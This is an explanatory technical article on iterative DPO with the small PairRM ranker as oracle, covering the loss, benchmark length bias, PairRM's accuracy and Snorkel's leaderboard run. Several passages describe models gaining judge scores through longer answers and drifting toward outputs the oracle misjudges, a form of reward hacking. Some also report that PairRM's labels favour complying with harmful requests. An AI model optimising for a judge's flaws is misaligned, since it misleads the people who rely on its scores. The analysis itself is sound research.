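# Small pairwise rankers as preference oracles in iterative DPO and self-play training

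## Iterative preference training and how it is scored

In preference training, developers adjust a chat model using judgements that one answer is better than another. This stage follows pre-training on large amounts of text and, usually, fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Developers like comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Iterative preference training repeats the stage several times, each time on new answers from the current version of the model.

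During 2024 many research groups ran this procedure on open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a much smaller model to judge the answers. The usual choice was PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranker that reads a prompt and two answers together and outputs how much better the first is than the second. The resulting models rose on public leaderboards, sometimes above far larger systems. Researchers have disagreed since then about how much of the improvement in rank came from better answers.

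### The loop

One round goes as follows.

1. Take a set of prompts.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
3. Ask a judge which answers are better, and keep a winner and a loser for each prompt.
4. Train the model on these pairs.
5. Start again from step 1 with the new model.

The judge in step 3 is called a preference oracle, though the term doesn't imply that its judgements are correct. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "a human annotator or a language model" that takes a prompt and two answers and returns 1 if it judges the first better and 0 if not. Averaging repeated judgements gives the probability that one answer beats the other.

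The pairs from step 3 are on-policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training). *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes a typical recipe, which samples five answers per prompt at temperature 0.8, scores them with PairRM, and labels the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Meng, Xia and Chen ran it in a single pass, while other teams ran three or more.

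Iterative training samples answers from the current model because other models wrote the answers in the existing public datasets of labelled pairs. A model trained on those pairs learns to tell apart texts it might never have produced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that on-policy answers, meaning those sampled from the model itself, make training act on the wordings the model generates. The need for them grows with each round, since the changed model makes different mistakes.

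But the advantage depends on the starting model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared fixed pairs from a public dataset with on-policy pairs, using PairRM to label both so that only the origin of the answers differed. They scored the models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (explained below). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, rose from 24.6% to 27.7% with fixed pairs and to 34.0% with on-policy pairs, and a further on-policy round brought it to 44.5%. Zephyr, a 7B model that had had only supervised fine-tuning, started at 8.1% and did better with fixed pairs (20.8%) than with on-policy pairs (13.7%), but an on-policy round after training on the fixed pairs raised it to 33.3%. The 2.7B model Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs varied examples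 from elsewhere and can benefit from its own answers only later.

On a rival view, the origin of the answers matters less than the gap in quality between them. Lambert reports that two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on chosen answers from a 32B model and rejected answers from a 0.6B model of the same family, with no on-policy samples in the pairs.

Iterative training needs an automatic oracle mainly because there are so many answers to judge. Sixty thousand prompts with five answers each produce 300,000 answers, and the next round produces 300,000 new ones. A university group cannot afford enough human annotators to keep up. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when these methods took shape, could keep up at a price such a group could afford, and some teams used it. Wu and colleagues contrast their work with Direct Nash Optimization, a method from the same months that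 used GPT-4 to score every answer and also added GPT-4's own answers to the training data. This makes it hard to separate the training method's contribution from GPT-4's. A small open ranker costs little to run and keeps GPT-4 out of the training loop, at least directly, which matters when a GPT-4 model does the final grading. However, any systematic error in the ranker's judgments affects every pair in every round.

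### The DPO loss

Step 4 needs a rule for turning labelled pairs into changes in the model. Most teams used direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The older method had two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the expected score while holding the model close to its starting point:

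$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the solution expresses the reward through the probabilities. Write $\Delta_\pi(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, the logarithm of the factor by which a model $\pi$ makes that answer more or less probable than the starting model does:

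$$\Delta_\pi(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For the best model, $\pi^*$, the reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\Delta_{\pi^*}(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the difference $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning:

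$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one; $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such triples in the data.
- $\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y)$ is the log-ratio defined above, taken for the model in training, $\pi_\theta$.
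- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, the product of its probabilities for each token (word or piece of a word).
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before training.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into a probability.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant, 0.1 in the example below.

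This example uses one pair with invented log-probabilities. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The table gives two states the model might reach after training.

| | Reference | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −120 | −116 | −122 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer | −110 | −116 | −122 |
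| Change for chosen answer | | +4 | −2 |
| Change for rejected answer | | −6 | −12 |
| β × difference of the changes | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

In state A the loss has more than halved, but the model is still no more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. It has moved in the right direction, but it started from a reference that favoured the rejected answer. This happens in practice. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. State B has the same loss, but the chosen answer has become less likely. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that the lost probability may go to answers that are not in the data. Iterative training has an advantage here, because the next round samples from the updated model, so the oracle can judge the answers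 that gained probability.

The gradient (the direction and size of each update) includes a weight that is large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 in either state. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

DPO measures all changes in the model relative to the reference model. The reference also stands in for the KL penalty, which in the original problem keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In an iterative run, the team has to choose which model to use as the reference in each round. If they keep the original model, the penalty always covers the total change from that model. If they switch to the latest model, every log-ratio returns to zero at the start of the round, and the penalty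 covers only the change since then.

The exact solution above shows how much resetting the reference each round weakens the constraint keeping the model close to the original. If each round reaches its optimum and the oracle acts as a fixed score $r$, each round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, giving a factor of $\exp(3r/\beta)$ after three rounds. Three rounds at β = 0.1 with a reset reference are therefore equivalent to one round at β ≈ 0.033 with the original reference. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so this is roughly an upper bound on the effect. Still, each reset lets the model move further towards whatever the oracle scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

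### Prompts and starting models

Most of the PairRM experiments use the same materials, which makes them easier to compare than is usual in this field. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of roughly 60,000 prompts with answers from many models and ratings by GPT-4. It was the first widely used preference dataset rated by an AI system. The PairRM teams generally kept only the prompts. Lambert describes a check during the Tülu 3 project that found overlap between these prompts and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so gains on that test deserve some suspicion.

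The starting models are Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both were finished chat models before anyone applied PairRM to them. Meng and colleagues point out that neither company disclosed the full training procedure, so any improvements come on top of an unknown amount of earlier preference training.

### The three benchmarks

The headline numbers came from AlpacaEval 2.0, which consists of 805 single-turn instructions. The model under test answers each instruction, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with a reference answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. The reference model scores 50% against itself by construction.

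Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, many of them technical, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge. It first writes its own answer, then compares the model's answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and gives a verdict on a five-step scale. It does this twice per prompt. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing it with an opponent's.

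Meng and colleagues measured the scores below for the two starting models. They are the baseline for most of the gains that teams reported in 2024.

| | Prompts | Opponent | Score | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled win rate | 17.1% | 26.0% |
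| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Win rate | 12.6% | 22.3% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | none | Rating, 1–10 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

Small differences on these scales mean little. Sun and colleagues measured 24.6% for the same Llama model that scored 26.0% here. MT-Bench hardly separates the models. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in nine ways. With GPT-4 as judge, every MT-Bench rating fell between 7.5 and 7.8, while the length-controlled win rates ranged from 20.3% to 32.1%. The model with the lowest win rate had an MT-Bench rating of 7.8, above the 7.6 of the model with the highest win rate.

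### Correcting for length

As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour long answers, so a model can raise its score by writing more without getting any better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing one line of the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

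Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

In this formula, $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the reference model, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$. The model term captures the general difference in quality between the models. The length term divides the difference in length between the answers by its standard deviation (std), then applies tanh so that extra length counts for less and less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect for that pair of models. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty, and the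 ψ coefficients capture how strongly difficulty affects each model.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. This average is the length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would have been if the judge had compared answers of equal length. They estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model does not change existing scores.

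With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts. Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but that rise is less certain than the figures suggest (p = 0.07). The 38 models also varied widely in ability, so a measure that ranks them almost perfectly could still misorder two versions of one 7B model. The correction can be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, the raw score was 3.7% but the LC score was 25.9%, and a penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ lowered the LC score only to 12.2%. The regression doesn't correct for the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists or for its own style.

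When length-controlled (LC) win rates replaced raw ones on the March 2024 leaderboard, three entries with PairRM in their names, including one from Snorkel, each dropped eight places. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose twenty places.

### How these scores stand in 2026

In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert assigns all three benchmarks to an "early chat-phase" of evaluation, which gave way first to broad suites covering knowledge, mathematics and code, and then to hard reasoning and tool use. He writes that many models of that period came with scores "anywhere from misleading to meaningless", since their gains on automatic chat leaderboards did not bring proportionate gains in human votes or ordinary use. His examples, Direct Nash Optimization and self-rewarding models, were not trained with PairRM, but they used the same training loop and leaderboard as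 the models that were.

Researchers who study preference training have nevertheless kept using the benchmarks. *Instruction Quality Matters* (August 2026) reports raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses all three benchmarks in their 2024 form. Developers of new models have moved to newer benchmarks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for instance, reports scores on Arena-Hard 2.0, which has 750 new prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

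*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent check. It rebuilds the benchmarks so that any model can serve as judge. With the open model Gemma-4-31B as judge, Qwen3.5-9B won 78% of the AlpacaEval comparisons against the old GPT-4 Turbo answers. That figure can't be compared with the 2024 leaderboard, which used a different judge, but a baseline that a current 9B model beats so easily is no longer at the frontier. Lushtaku and colleagues also tested judges on the 20 models with the most votes in a recent set of human comparisons, all of them fairly strong. AlpacaEval's judging prompt, run with a newer OpenAI model, reached a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ranking (confidence interval 0.37 to 0.91). They attribute the drop from earlier figures to the models being closer in quality. They also warn that many published results can't be reproduced because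 OpenAI and other companies update and retire the closed models that these benchmarks use as judges.

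## How PairRM turns sampled answers into labels

PairRM comes from *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), which set out to combine 11 open chat models by giving every prompt to all of them and keeping the best answer. No single model was good enough to rely on, and even the strongest, Vicuna, came first on only 21% of 5,000 instructions. Existing rankers scored each answer separately. Jiang and colleagues argued that this works badly when all the answers are fairly good, since even people find it hard to grade an answer without another to compare it with. Their ranker therefore compares answers in pairs. PairRM is a later version, retrained on preference data. Its task in iterative training is harder than the original one because the answers it compares all come from the same model.

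### From two answers to a score

PairRM is built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft encoder. An encoder doesn't write text. It converts its input into vectors, and every token can affect the vector of every other token, including earlier ones. In the design that Jiang and colleagues describe, the prompt and the two answers form one sequence, with a marker in front of each part. A small output layer takes the vectors at the markers and computes a score for each answer. The difference between these scores is the relative score $s(y, y')$, which is positive when the ranker rates $y$ above $y'$. Wu and colleagues convert it to a win probability with the logistic function:

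$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(y,y')\big)$$

LLM-Blender's Hugging Face page for PairRM gives two examples with scores. As a reply to "hello!", "hi!" scores 1.90 against an obscene dismissal, a win probability of 87%. As a reply to "I love you!", "I hate you!" scores −1.25 against "I love you, too!", which still gives it a 22% chance of winning. Both probabilities are moderate for such lopsided pairs. They also may not be well calibrated, because the loss in the 2023 paper applies the logistic function to each answer's own score rather than to the difference between the two scores. Calibration matters most for SPPO, which trains on the probabilities.

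The order of the two answers also affects the score. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to reduce this effect, and their ranker compares each pair in both orders at test time. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the output of such joint rankers "highly asymmetric" even after shuffling, though it proposes a rival design.

### Training data

LLM-Blender lists six training datasets:

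- OpenAI's summary comparisons, in which people chose between summaries, many of them of Reddit posts
- OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, in which people chose between answers researched on the web
- Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people chose between chat replies
- Chatbot Arena conversations, with users' votes
- UltraFeedback, with ratings by GPT-4
- a synthetic instruction dataset named after the language model GPT-J; LLM-Blender doesn't state who or what labelled it

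LLM-Blender describes all six of PairRM's training datasets as human-preference data, but the preferences in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, a much stronger language model. GPT-4's preferences could therefore reach the trained models through PairRM even when a team kept GPT-4 out of the training loop.

The 2024 teams also took their prompts from UltraFeedback, so PairRM's training data probably included many of the same prompts, with answers from other models. Its labels may therefore be more accurate in those experiments than on unfamiliar prompts.

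### From five answers to one pair

Wu and colleagues sample K = 5 answers per prompt and give each one its average score against all five, itself included:

$$\bar{s}(y_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y_i, y_k)$$

The answer with the highest average score becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. Wu and colleagues took this rule from Snorkel's earlier model. The default rule in the LLM-Blender paper is similar, but it adds up the scores from both orders. The two rules give the same ranking whenever swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the score. A fixed bonus for the answer shown first wouldn't change the ranking, since it would raise every average equally.

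Five answers form 10 pairs, so one round with 20,000 prompts takes 200,000 comparisons, or 400,000 if PairRM compares each pair in both orders. The formula as written has 25 terms per prompt, or 500,000 in total, but 100,000 of those compare an answer with itself. A reward model that scores answers one at a time needs only 100,000 evaluations. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the gap widens with more answers because the number of pairs grows with the square of K. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. Comparing five answers takes modest compute, since PairRM is small and generates no text. Jiang and colleagues also offer a shortcut that keeps the best answer so far and compares it with the next one. This takes only four pairs for five answers, but it finds only the best answer, and preference training also needs a rejected one.

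The rule discards the three middle answers, and some evidence suggests that this helps. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained with DPO on clear preferences alone with models trained on the same data plus near-ties. Adding near-ties made results worse at almost every distance from the reference model. On a summarization task judged by PairRM, the best win rate was 71.5% with clear pairs only and 69.5% with near-ties added.

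Picking the extremes also overrepresents the ranker's mistakes in the selected pairs, because the highest of five noisy scores is more likely than the others to be an overestimate and the lowest is more likely to be an underestimate. In translation runs where an automatic metric labelled the best and worst of 32 samples, Chen and colleagues found that a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model led to long, repetitive translations, which the metric scored highly.

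### A cycle among three answers

A Bradley-Terry model places all answers on a single scale, but PairRM's preferences may not fit on one. Suppose PairRM gives $s(A,B) = 1.0$, $s(B,C) = 0.5$ and $s(C,A) = 0.2$ for answers A, B and C, where a positive score favors the first answer and swapping the two answers reverses the sign. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A Bradley-Terry model with the first two scores would have to place A 1.5 above C.

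| | against A | against B | against C | Mean score | Mean win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.27 | 56% |
| B | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.17 | 46% |
| C | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.10 | 48% |

A is chosen and B is rejected, even though B beats C with a probability of 62%. B finishes last because it loses heavily to A. If the model had sampled only B and C, B would have been chosen. B's label therefore depends on which other answers the model sampled.

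The resulting pair agrees with PairRM's direct comparison of A and B, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose instead that A beats C by 1.0, C beats B by 1.0, and B beats A by 0.1. The means are 0.3 for A, 0 for C and −0.3 for B. A is again chosen and B rejected, although PairRM rates B slightly higher when it compares the two directly.

Other ways of ranking the three answers in the table are no better. Each answer has one win and one loss, so counting wins gives a three-way tie. The sequential shortcut can return any of the three, depending on which two it compares first.

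DPO needs one answer marked better and another marked worse, but a pairwise judge's preferences can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, that no ranking can reproduce. Averaging the scores is a reasonable way to force a ranking, but it hides this conflict. The resulting labels also omit the margins, so the DPO loss treats a 73% preference for A over B exactly as it would a 99% preference. The scores don't show whether a cycle reflects human taste or noise in a small ranker.

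### How much of each answer PairRM reads

LLM-Blender gives PairRM's input limits as 1,224 tokens for the prompt, 412 for each answer and 2,048 in total. On AlpacaEval 2.0, answers from Snorkel's model averaged about 2,700 characters, compared with 1,676 for the model it started from. At roughly four characters per token, the 412-token limit would cut off a 2,700-character answer after about 1,650 characters, removing about 39% of it.

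In practice this rarely happens, because the 412-token limit applies only when the prompt fills its whole allowance. In LLM-Blender's published code, the two answers share whatever the prompt leaves free:

$$\text{tokens per answer} = \frac{2048 - \text{tokens in prompt}}{2}$$

A 50-token prompt leaves 999 tokens for each answer, or about 4,000 characters, so a 2,700-character answer fits in full. PairRM truncates an answer of that length only when the prompt exceeds about 700 tokens. It cuts around 22% of the answer with a 1,000-token prompt and 39% at the prompt limit. Code and languages other than English usually need more tokens per character, so they would hit the limits sooner.

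Truncation is a problem mainly for long prompts and for answers well above the average length. PairRM drops the end of the text in these cases, so a mistake or a broken-off sentence there can't lower the score. maywell, an independent developer who retrained PairRM as *Better Implementation of PairRM*, points out that the original cuts off the end of long prompts, which can be serious because the actual question may come last.

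### How accurate the labels are

LLM-Blender reports how often PairRM agreed with reference judgements on three tests. Auto-J covers tasks such as summarizing, coding and creative writing. HHH tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The third uses human judgements of MT-Bench answers.

| | Auto-J | HHH | MT-Bench human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM (0.4B) | 59.1% | 84.6% | 59.0% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 59.9% | 83.7% | 56.0% |
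| GPT-4 | 61.9% | 88.7% | 63.9% |
| Random guessing | | 50.0% | 34.3% |

On average, PairRM matched a reward model more than 30 times its size and came within five points of GPT-4, so it was a sensible choice of oracle at the end of 2023. The gap to GPT-4 was larger on Auto-J's coding tasks, where GPT-4 agreed with the reference judgement 69% of the time and PairRM 58%.

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of prompts with one better and one worse answer, shows more of PairRM's weaknesses. PairRM was the smallest model in the benchmark's first evaluation. The best models in the small class, with 3 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, scored about 70%. maywell lists PairRM's results for each of 23 test sets, and their unweighted average is 60%, where random guessing would score 50%. The official total weights the sets differently.

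| Category | Test sets | PairRM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary requests (5 sets) | 76–98% |
| Chat Hard | Difficult MT-Bench questions | 65% |
| Chat Hard | Natural instruction-following pairs | 80% |
| Chat Hard | Adversarial instruction-following pairs (4 sets) | 30–60% |
| Safety | Requests a model should refuse (4 sets) | 1–37% |
| Safety | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 95% |
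| Reasoning | Code in six programming languages | 60–69% |
| Reasoning | Mathematics | 33% |

PairRM is good at telling a strong chat answer from a weak one. The adversarial pairs are harder because the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. PairRM scored below chance on two of the four adversarial sets and exactly at chance on a third, which suggests that it relies heavily on how an answer looks.

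PairRM's safety results are more extreme. It preferred the refusal in 1% of pairs for offensive requests and 8% for dangerous ones. A model trained on these labels would learn to refuse less, although this matters little if few training prompts call for a refusal. The problem is not visible in PairRM's score on the harmlessness part of HHH, which is 84%.

After maywell retrained the ranker with a new prompt format, a longer input limit and a dataset cleared of empty answers, its accuracy rose from 1% to 94% on the offensive requests and from 8% to 73% on the dangerous ones. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the safety failure. The average over all sets rose to 69%, but the new version did worse on all four adversarial sets, so it didn't get better at judging whether an answer follows the instruction.

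The most favourable evidence comes from summarization. Chen and colleagues wanted a cheaper judge than GPT-4 for TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task. They sampled summaries from a 2.8B model before and after DPO, at several temperatures, and compared the eight resulting sets with 256 human-written summaries. GPT-4 gave the eight sets win rates of 22% to 52%. PairRM's win rates were 0.4 to 5.1 points higher, but the two judges ranked the sets almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.95).

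This is good evidence for using PairRM to compare whole systems on this task. It is weaker evidence for using PairRM to label pairs, because preference training depends on individual verdicts, and two judges can agree on averages over 256 summaries while disagreeing about many individual ones. The systems also differed widely, partly because high temperatures produce poor summaries. PairRM had an advantage too, since one of its six training sets, OpenAI's summary comparisons, covers the same task.

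### Small reward models in 2025 and 2026

Later work shows that a model of this size can be much more accurate, at least on some kinds of task. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) trained rankers from ModernBERT, a newer family of encoders. Like PairRM, these rankers read both answers together. Each comparison is phrased as a sentence with a blank, which the model fills with the number of the better answer. One version used a separate specialist for each area, and another used a single generalist. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, with the two chat categories merged.

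| | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's specialists | 0.4B each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| Pan's generalist | 0.4B | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.4B | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Pan acknowledges that the comparison with the 70B model isn't like for like, because official RewardBench scoring gives a reward model one answer at a time. Even so, the specialists scored far higher than PairRM in reasoning and safety. But in chat, OpenAssistant's older reward model, which uses the same encoder as PairRM, beat the new specialist by four points. Extra training on conversations raised the specialist to 83.9%, about level with the older model. Pan attributes the weaker chat results to a shortage of good conversational comparisons and to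 the fact that encoders, unlike most large reward models, don't start out as chat models. The 2024 experiments needed an oracle mainly for chat, where small rankers have improved least.

Larger models still tend to rank higher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open reward models with their RewardBench ranks from September 2025. The three 27B models ranked 3rd, 4th and 6th, and the smallest, a 2B model, ranked 40th. Training also matters. A 3B model in 23rd place was just ahead of the 8B ArmoRM, which later replaced PairRM in SimPO.

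Benchmark accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model is in training. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares reward models for programming on RM-Bench, another accuracy test. Its own 1.7B reward model scored 78.8, below the 81.5 of the general-purpose SkyworkRM-8B. But when each served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model trained with the 1.7B reward model averaged 35.4 on coding benchmarks, and the one trained with SkyworkRM-8B averaged 29.3. PairRM's 60% on RewardBench is therefore a reason for caution, but the performance of models trained on its labels is a more direct test.

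## Snorkel's three rounds of DPO with PairRM

In January 2024 Snorkel AI, a company that sells software for producing training data, released a 7B chat model it had trained on PairRM's labels. One version of the model ranked second on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, behind GPT-4 Turbo, and other groups soon adopted the training method.

### The recipe

Snorkel AI trained *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO* from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in three rounds. In each round, the team took a different third of the UltraFeedback prompts (20,000), sampled five answers to each from the current model, and ranked them with PairRM. It then applied DPO to the top and bottom answers and used the resulting model in the next round. Over the three rounds, the models generated 300,000 answers, of which 120,000 were used in training pairs.

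No other language model wrote any of those answers. Outside judgement came in only through PairRM, which had itself learned partly from GPT-4's ratings.

Snorkel used the model from each round as the base for the next, which suggests that it also reset the DPO reference each round. It published its training pairs and pointed to an existing Hugging Face recipe for the training code, but the model's page doesn't list the learning rate, β or sampling temperature.

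In Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024), Hoang Tran, one of the model's three developers, explained some of the training choices. In earlier experiments with reinforcement learning, the loss had sometimes exploded and the model had become very repetitive. DPO was more stable and cheaper. Training on the model's own answers also let it pick up habits that nobody had written into the data. Tran gives the example of a model that happens to say "thank you" and keeps doing so because users like it. The same process would reinforce a habit that the ranker ranks highly but users don't like.

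### What the company wanted to show

Snorkel AI assumed that a model that ranks answers is easier to build than a large set of good handwritten answers, so a business could build a small reward model for its own needs and use it to steer a much larger language model. In an announcement published the day before its conference for business customers, Snorkel AI (2024) presented the leaderboard result as evidence for this approach and for Snorkel Flow, the product customers would use to create the reward model's labels.

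The experiment tested only part of that argument. Snorkel AI used PairRM, a general-purpose ranker that anyone can download, without modifying it. The company acknowledged this and explained that a general ranker was enough for a general benchmark. The result is evidence that a small ranker can change the behaviour of a much larger model, but not that a specialised reward model works equally well, which is what the company was selling. Tran gives the example of a bank whose chatbot must never offer personal financial advice. The bank's own experts would have to build that rule into a reward model, because PairRM does not include it. By April Snorkel AI expected not to use PairRM for its customers.

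Snorkel says its emphasis on customers' own experts is also why it prefers an external ranker to having the model grade its own answers, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models, a paper published a few days earlier.

### The leaderboard result

The model's raw win rate was 30.22%, up from 14.72% for the starting model. This placed it third, behind GPT-4 Turbo and Snorkel's own best-of-16 entry, in which the model writes 16 answers and PairRM picks one. The best-of-16 entry came second with 34.86%.

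Snorkel AI later said it had beaten the next-best competitor by more than seven points. Without best-of-16, which generates sixteen answers for every one that a user sees, the model's lead was 4.6 points smaller.

Snorkel AI cautioned that longer answers could be one reason for the high rank, because GPT-4 Turbo "exhibits a bias towards longer responses" and PairRM might have the same bias. By April, the company said that PairRM did favour longer answers and that this had encouraged longer outputs from the model.

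Snorkel AI also asked the leaderboard's maintainers to adjust for length. Its researcher Viet Hoang Tran Duong suggested a length-balanced win rate. This splits the prompts by whether the tested model's answer is longer or shorter than the reference answer, computes a win rate for each group and averages the two. Dubois and colleagues found this too easy to game. Truncating GPT-4's weaker answers raised its length-balanced score by 40.8 points, but raised its score by only 8.5 points under the regression they adopted instead. The new LC win rate lowered Snorkel's best-of-16 score from 34.9% to 30.0%. By 9 April the entry was in 12th place, partly because newer models had joined the leaderboard. Snorkel's account of the length problem is more credible because the company had argued for a change that lowered its own rank.

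### Two runs of nearly the same recipe

Wu and colleagues later tested Snorkel's released model on more benchmarks and ran iterative DPO themselves as a baseline for SPPO. They kept Snorkel's starting model, prompts and three-way split, and again sampled five answers per prompt and used PairRM to choose the top and bottom ones. In each round they chose the training settings that gave the highest win rate on held-out prompts, as judged by PairRM. The table gives their measurements. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and the last row averages six standard tests with fixed answers, including GSM8K.

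| | Starting model | Snorkel's model | Rerun, round 1 | Rerun, round 2 | Rerun, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 17.11% | 26.39% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% |
| Raw win rate | 14.72% | 30.22% | 20.44% | 24.46% | 23.39% |
| Average length (characters) | 1,676 | 2,736 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6% | 20.7% | | | |
| MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.58 | 7.02 | 7.06 | 7.09 |
| GSM8K | 41.93% | 36.77% | 40.33% | 39.95% | 32.30% |
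| Average of six tests | 65.74% | 66.31% | 65.62% | 65.38% | 64.52% |

Snorkel's model improved clearly on both pairwise benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard result extends the gain to harder prompts, but that score isn't corrected for length. On AlpacaEval, the model gained 15.5 points before length correction and 9.3 after it, and its answers became 63% longer.

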